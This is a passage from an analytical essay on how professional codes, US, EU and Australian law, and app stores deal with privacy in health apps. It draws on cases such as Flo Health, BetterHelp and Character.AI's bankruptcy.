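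The procedure is also a poor fit for misuse of health data. Users may take years to discover where an app sent their records, and by then the 180 days will usually have passed, although the chair can make an exception. ACM may decline or postpone a complaint when a court or government is already dealing with the matter. This avoids contradictory findings, but regulators are most likely to take an interest in the worst cases, so ACM may act on those last or not at all. ACM also cannot compensate users, because it deals only with violations of its own policies.

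Secrecy weakens the deterrent further. ACM keeps its proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever disciplined anyone over a health app. In 2023, it consulted members on a draft policy that would have let it tell an offender's employer about a serious violation. Its lawyers warned of a "significant" risk of a defamation claim.

### What became of licensing for software engineers

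A licence would give a public board power over developers who never joined a society. ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, the year it announced the joint code for them, because it considered licensing premature. The IEEE Computer Society was more willing. It worked with two other engineering bodies and the Texas licensing board to develop a professional exam in software engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

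NCEES, the council that runs licensing exams for American engineers, first offered a software engineering exam in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and 19 registered for the next. NCEES discontinued it after April 2019.

According to IEEE-USA InSight, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, and many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. Those who have that background can still take an exam in computer engineering, which covers some software design. But few employers asked for a licence and most developers could work without one, so developers had little reason to study for it.

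Even if the licence had been popular, a board could only have stopped engineers from practising. Managers, who often decide whether a cycle tracker includes an advertising company's code, would not have needed a licence.

### Which apps US health privacy law leaves out

The privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 apply to health insurers, most healthcare providers, the companies that process their claims, and contractors who handle health data for any of these. They don't apply to health data in general, so the maker of a cycle tracker that a woman downloads herself is normally outside HIPAA. If her clinic hires the same company to monitor patients, HIPAA covers the records the company keeps for the clinic.

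A diagnosis can also lose HIPAA's protection when a patient asks her hospital to send it to an app she has chosen. The hospital must still protect its own copy, but HIPAA generally doesn't cover the app's copy, and few users could be expected to know this.

Other laws fill part of the gap:

| Law | Main duty for a health app | Who can act | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Don't deceive users or treat them unfairly | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An order, often without a fine for a first violation |
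| Health Breach Notification Rule | Tell users and the FTC about a breach | FTC | A fine of over $50,000 per violation |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Get consent for collection or sharing that the service doesn't need | The state's attorney general and individuals | Damages and fines |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Don't process health data without explicit consent or another listed justification | National regulators and individuals | Damages, and a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

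The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to. Since a privacy policy is a statement to consumers, a company that breaks its own policy may have deceived them. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If a company later violates an FTC order, it can face a large fine for each violation.

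The FTC issued the Health Breach Notification Rule in 2009 with online services for storing medical records in mind. In 2021, it announced that the rule also covered many health apps, and in 2024 it amended the text to make this clearer. A "breach" now expressly includes sharing data without the user's authorisation, so a company that secretly gives records to an advertiser has to notify its users. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against the prescription discount service GoodRx, which paid $1.5 million. The rule covers an app only if the app can draw data from more than one source, such as the user's entries and a wristband, so a mood diary that can store only what the user types may not be covered.

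Washington's act took effect for most companies in March 2024. A company needs consent to collect more health data than the service a user requested requires, and separate consent to share them. It can sell them only with a signed authorisation, which expires after a year. The act also covers data that a company infers, such as that someone is probably pregnant, based on her shopping. These rules are close to ACM's principle 1.6, but breaking them carries penalties. However, a person who sues under the act must show an injury to her "business or property", and embarrassment alone may not qualify.

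European law puts health data in a special category that companies may not process unless a listed exception applies. For a commercial app, that exception is usually explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the special protection also covers data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. A company that infers depression from typing would therefore find it hard to argue that it handles only typing data. European law fits the definition of a health app better than HIPAA does, because its protection depends on what the data reveal rather than on who holds them.

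Australian law goes further in one respect. Parker, Karliychuk and colleagues (2017) report in *A health app developer's guide to law and policy* that an app may not collect and share sensitive information for reasons unrelated to its main function, even with full disclosure and consent. They identified 29 laws, industry codes and other policies relevant to mental health apps in Australia. Of these, 18 covered only one or two of the subjects developers had to consider, such as privacy or advertising, so a developer who carefully followed several of them could still miss a duty.

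### State laws on AI therapy

In 2025, several American states began to regulate chatbots that discuss mental health with users. Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and set fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals there may still use AI for administrative work. Nevada prohibited AI providers from presenting their systems as able to provide mental healthcare.

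Whether these laws apply depends on what counts as therapy. A company could call its chatbot a "wellness companion" and argue that the ban doesn't apply, although users might confide in it as much as they would in one sold as therapy.

Utah instead regulates conduct. Suppliers of mental health chatbots must disclose that the chatbot is not human and, with some exceptions, may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or messages. A developer can follow these rules without deciding whether its chatbot provides therapy.

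California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue. The general codes leave open what a mood tracker should do in a crisis. The California law answers part of that question for chatbots by requiring a referral, the least intrusive response, but it does not require the company to alert anyone else.

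### Flo Health

Flo, a cycle tracker with millions of users, shows how several of these laws work in practice. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, Flo Health's privacy policy said it would not share information about users' cycles, pregnancies and symptoms with outside companies, but the app sent such information to Facebook, Google and others between 2016 and 2019.

The *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the Flo app sent data to Facebook, whose parent is now Meta. New users had to complete a survey before they could use the app. Each time a user answered a question and tapped "Next", code written by Flo recorded an event and passed it to Facebook's SDK.

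| What happened in the app | What the SDK sent |
|---|---|
| The user chose "I want to get pregnant" | An event named "R_CHOOSE_GOAL", with a value meaning "get pregnant" |
| She gave the date of her last period | The value "known" |
| She gave her year of birth | Her age and an age range |
| The app opened her calendar | The day of her cycle and a label such as "pregnancy" or "after fertility window" |
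| The SDK started working | Identifiers for her phone and for advertising |

Flo did not send the date of a user's last period when she entered it. But if the app reported moments later that she was on day 16 of her cycle, Meta could work out that her period had started 15 days earlier. Meta could link this to her Facebook profile through the identifiers, which the SDK collected even from women who had no profile.

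Flo stopped the sharing in February 2019, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. The company settled with the FTC in 2021 without admitting wrongdoing or paying any money. The FTC's order required it to notify affected users, tell the recipients to destroy the data, and get an outside review of its privacy practices. Before sharing health information again, Flo must explain what it will share, with whom and why, separately from its privacy policy, and get the user's express consent. This requirement specifies informed consent much more exactly than anything in the professional codes.

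Two of the five commissioners objected that the FTC should also have charged Flo under the Health Breach Notification Rule. The majority did not bring that charge, but the FTC's later position on health apps suggests that the objection had merit.

Users had meanwhile sued Flo, Meta, Google and the analytics company Flurry. In May 2025, the court allowed some claims to proceed on behalf of all American users who had entered menstrual or pregnancy information during the period covered by the lawsuit, and others on behalf of only the users in California. Flurry had already settled, Google settled shortly before the trial in July, and Flo settled during it.

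The claim that seemed to fit best was under California's law on the confidentiality of medical information. However, Judge James Donato told the users' lawyers that they appeared to have "an insurmountable problem", because the evidence did not fit the statute's definitions of patients, healthcare providers or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled. Like HIPAA, the law was hard to apply because Flo wasn't a clinic, even though the data were medical in the ordinary sense.

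The claim against Meta relied on a 1960s wiretapping law that forbids eavesdropping on or recording a confidential communication without consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping*. Meta argued that it had told developers not to send such data, and that Flo was responsible for sending them anyway. According to the National Law Review, the jury found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded the communications, that users reasonably expected privacy, and that they had not consented. The eight jurors reached their unanimous verdict in about three hours in early August 2025.

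In September 2025, the judge rejected Meta's requests to overturn the verdict. He also ruled that the law provides $5,000 per violation even if the person cannot prove financial loss. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reports that the users' lawyers estimated about 1.6 million possible claimants, which would come to $8 billion at one violation each. The judge indicated at a hearing that he favoured the users' plan for claims but did not rule on it that day. *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (Grande, 2025) reports that Meta was already preparing an appeal. In June 2026, the users' lawyers' summary of the case, Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, still listed no damages from Meta.

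The other three companies agreed to pay $59.5 million. Google will pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, according to Claims Journal (2025), and Flurry will pay the remaining $3.5 million. Flo will also display a prominent privacy notice on its website, the HIPAA Journal reports. In October 2026, the judge said he would give final approval, but he cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. That leaves roughly $41 million before other costs, or about $26 each if 1.6 million people claimed. Fewer may have claimed, though the settlement covers users nationwide.

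In October 2026, TechRadar's *Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent* reported a multi-year partnership between Flo and Google. Such a partnership is compatible with the FTC's order if users really consent.

Since 1992, ACM's code has plainly required consent for new uses of personal information, and Flo broke that requirement. The developers who named the events could see what those events described. At the trial, the experts for the users, for Flo and for Meta all agreed that developers should check how outside components behave.

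The codes are less clear about Meta's part. Principle 1.6 limits what a system collects, but it doesn't specify what the maker of an SDK should do about sensitive data that it has told developers not to send. Forbidding such data in the terms of use takes much less effort than checking event names from thousands of apps. The jury's verdict suggests that forbidding it in the terms was not enough, though the verdict doesn't bind other courts.

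### BetterHelp

BetterHelp sells online counselling with human therapists. New customers answer questions on topics such as depression, medication and suicidal thoughts. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, the company promised people at various times that their answers would stay private between them and their counsellor, and that it would never share their email addresses with anyone. It also displayed a seal that implied compliance with HIPAA, although no government agency had reviewed its practices.

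The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave customers' data to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. In 2017 and 2018, BetterHelp uploaded over seven million email addresses to Facebook, which matched more than four million of them to user accounts. BetterHelp also used information about who had been in therapy before to find similar people and advertise to them.

An email address looks harmless beside a diagnosis, but BetterHelp's list contained people who had sought counselling, so being on it was health information.

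According to the complaint, in 2017 BetterHelp gave a junior analyst most of the authority over its use of Facebook's advertising services. The analyst had recently left university, had never worked in marketing and had little training in protecting health data. Better personal ethics might have helped, but the company had put someone without the necessary knowledge in charge of a very sensitive list.

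BetterHelp settled in 2023 for $7.8 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and described its practices as standard in the industry. The FTC used the money for partial refunds, the first time it had returned money to people over the misuse of their health data. About 800,000 customers were eligible, which works out to a little under $10 each. The settlement equaled roughly three days of BetterHelp's 2022 revenue, which was about $1 billion.

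The order's other terms are stricter and last for 20 years. BetterHelp may not share health data for advertising, and it needs express consent to share the data for other purposes. It also had to ask recipients to delete the data they had received, and it must limit how long it keeps data. Flo may still share health data with advertisers if users agree, so BetterHelp's ban protects people who would tap "agree" without reading.

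This duty was also clear. ACM's principle on honesty, its rule on secondary use and the 1999 code's requirement of proper authorisation all forbid what the FTC described. The American Statistical Association's item on privacy assurances would also cover the seal, if the people responsible considered themselves statistical practitioners. The argument that everyone in the industry did the same explains how the practice could seem normal to the staff, but the principle is still clear.

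### Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional AI companions, raises a harder question about ownership. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. A buyer might want its records of users' conversations, and TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to selling them.

In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that the service would continue and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

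American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company promised in its privacy policy not to transfer the data. But many companies reserve the right to transfer data when the business changes ownership. A person who confided in a chatbot may therefore have agreed to let an unknown future owner read what she wrote. The court's duty to creditors also weighs against deleting the chats, because deletion could make the company less valuable.

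None of the main codes has a clause on what should happen to personal data when a company fails. Principle 1.6 requires consent to use data for a new purpose, but a new owner that runs the same service can claim that the purpose hasn't changed. The rule would clearly apply if the owner used the chats for advertising. Deleting old conversations by default would leave less to sell. Excluding minors' data protects the youngest users, but adults may have disclosed equally damaging secrets.

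### App stores and the Transparency for Trust principles

Apple and Google can act faster than any court because they decide which apps most people can easily install. Apple's rules forbid apps from using or disclosing health data for advertising. If an app breaks a store's rules, the store can remove it within a day, wherever the developer lives.

But the stores have to notice the violation first. According to the users' complaint, Flo was the most downloaded health app in Apple's store around the time it was sending data to Facebook. The stores also earn money from apps, so removing a popular one costs them money. Google, which owns a store, was also a defendant in the Flo case, so it is hardly a disinterested judge of how advertising companies obtain data.

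Wykes and Schueller (2019), in *Why Reviewing Apps Is Not Enough*, wanted the stores to publish basic facts about every health app at the point of download. Their four Transparency for Trust principles each come with three questions:

- **Privacy and data security:** What data leave the phone? How does the company store them? Who has access?
- **Development:** How did the intended users help to design the app? How did they help to test it? Has anyone independent evaluated whether it is easy to use?
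- **Feasibility:** What proportion of users still use it after two weeks? What harmful events occurred, and how often? Has anyone independent evaluated this?
- **Benefits:** How does the app affect the health condition? What percentage of users got no benefit or got worse? Do the benefits outweigh the costs?

They tried the questions on four apps, using the information available with each app. BlueIce, which clinicians prescribe to young people who self-harm, kept all its data on the phone. Its makers reported that 93% of users were still using it after two weeks and that 73% harmed themselves less after 12 weeks. Calm, which Apple named app of the year in 2017, disclosed that data such as location left the phone but didn't explain how it stored this data. It reported no research on clinical outcomes.

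A blank answer is also useful, because Wykes and Schueller expected blanks to push companies to collect the missing evidence. Their questions also let people make their own trade-offs, which an overall score out of ten would hide. For example, one user might accept some data sharing from an app that works, while another might not accept any.

The weakness is that the company supplies the answers. BlueIce's 73% figure came from a trial without a comparison group, so some of those young people might have improved anyway, and a shopper would not learn this from the number. On privacy, Wykes and Schueller acknowledge that only a full audit can show whether an app does what its maker claims. BetterHelp would probably have named only the counsellor if asked who had access to a user's data.

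The stores have since adopted part of the idea. Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. But developers fill in the labels themselves, and neither store requires answers about benefits or harm for every health app. A label is still a public statement that a regulator can later call deceptive.

Independent review is more reliable but slow. Wykes and Schueller counted 78 apps in the English health service's library, when about 325,000 health apps existed. The service had closed an earlier library after a review found serious faults in accredited apps. Parker and colleagues cite a study in which 73 of the 79 apps tested from the earlier library did not encrypt the data they stored. A store could probably do more good by testing the traffic of its hundred most popular health apps than by asking the makers of all 325,000 apps to describe themselves.

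### Objections to relying on the law

Legal enforcement is slow. Flo stopped sending the data in February 2019, and the judge said he would approve the users' settlement in October 2026. Orders to delete data also cannot reverse what the recipients have already learned. The professional codes have an advantage in principle, because a developer who follows one can prevent the transfer.

Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the violation. Parker and colleagues think Australian privacy policies are not enforced well enough, partly because regulators rely on complaints from people who may not know the law or where their data went. They add that authorities struggle to trace data through a chain of companies or to enforce local law against developers abroad. In the Flo case, journalists discovered the data sharing by testing apps. A regulator with a small lab to examine app traffic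 could run similar tests without waiting for a complaint.

Another objection is that penalties are too small to deter anyone. Suppose a company expects to earn $5 million from sharing data and thinks it has a 10% chance of getting caught. On purely financial grounds, only a penalty above $50 million would deter it. BetterHelp paid less than a sixth of that, and Flo paid nothing in its first settlement with the FTC.

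This objection is less convincing than it was a few years ago, at least for the largest companies. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about its privacy practices. The case did not concern a health app, but Law360's *Takeaways From Meta's $25B Data Privacy Trial Loss* reports that observers believe the sum is the largest commercial verdict in American history, without adjusting for inflation. Meta also faces claims over health data from healthcare providers' websites. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a California judge has allowed these claims to proceed for four groups of Facebook users. Fixed damages per person make such cases dangerous for a company, because the total grows with the number of users. A start-up with no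 money is harder to deter this way because it can go bankrupt.

Even a large settlement may not compensate people for their loss of privacy. In August 2026, an appeals court upheld a settlement in which Google pays $62 million over location data and the users get nothing. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*, the money goes to the users' lawyers and outside organisations because the judges accepted that paying everyone would be "infeasible". Such a settlement can still deter companies.

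The most serious objection is that companies can comply through fine print. Deception law punishes broken promises, so a company may be safest promising very little. If BetterHelp had disclosed its advertising practices on page 12 of a privacy policy and had never promised anyone confidentiality, the FTC would have had a weaker case, but customers would have been no better off. Laws that require consent can have a similar result, because a company may respond by adding another screen with an "agree" button.

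Regulators have partly addressed the problem of unread consent terms by prescribing how apps must ask for consent, as the FTC did for Flo, or by banning a practice outright, as it did for BetterHelp. Bans are more reliable because they protect users who don't read the terms. A ban on all sharing would stop a user who wants to give her sleep records to medical researchers, but a ban on sharing health data for advertising would largely avoid this problem.
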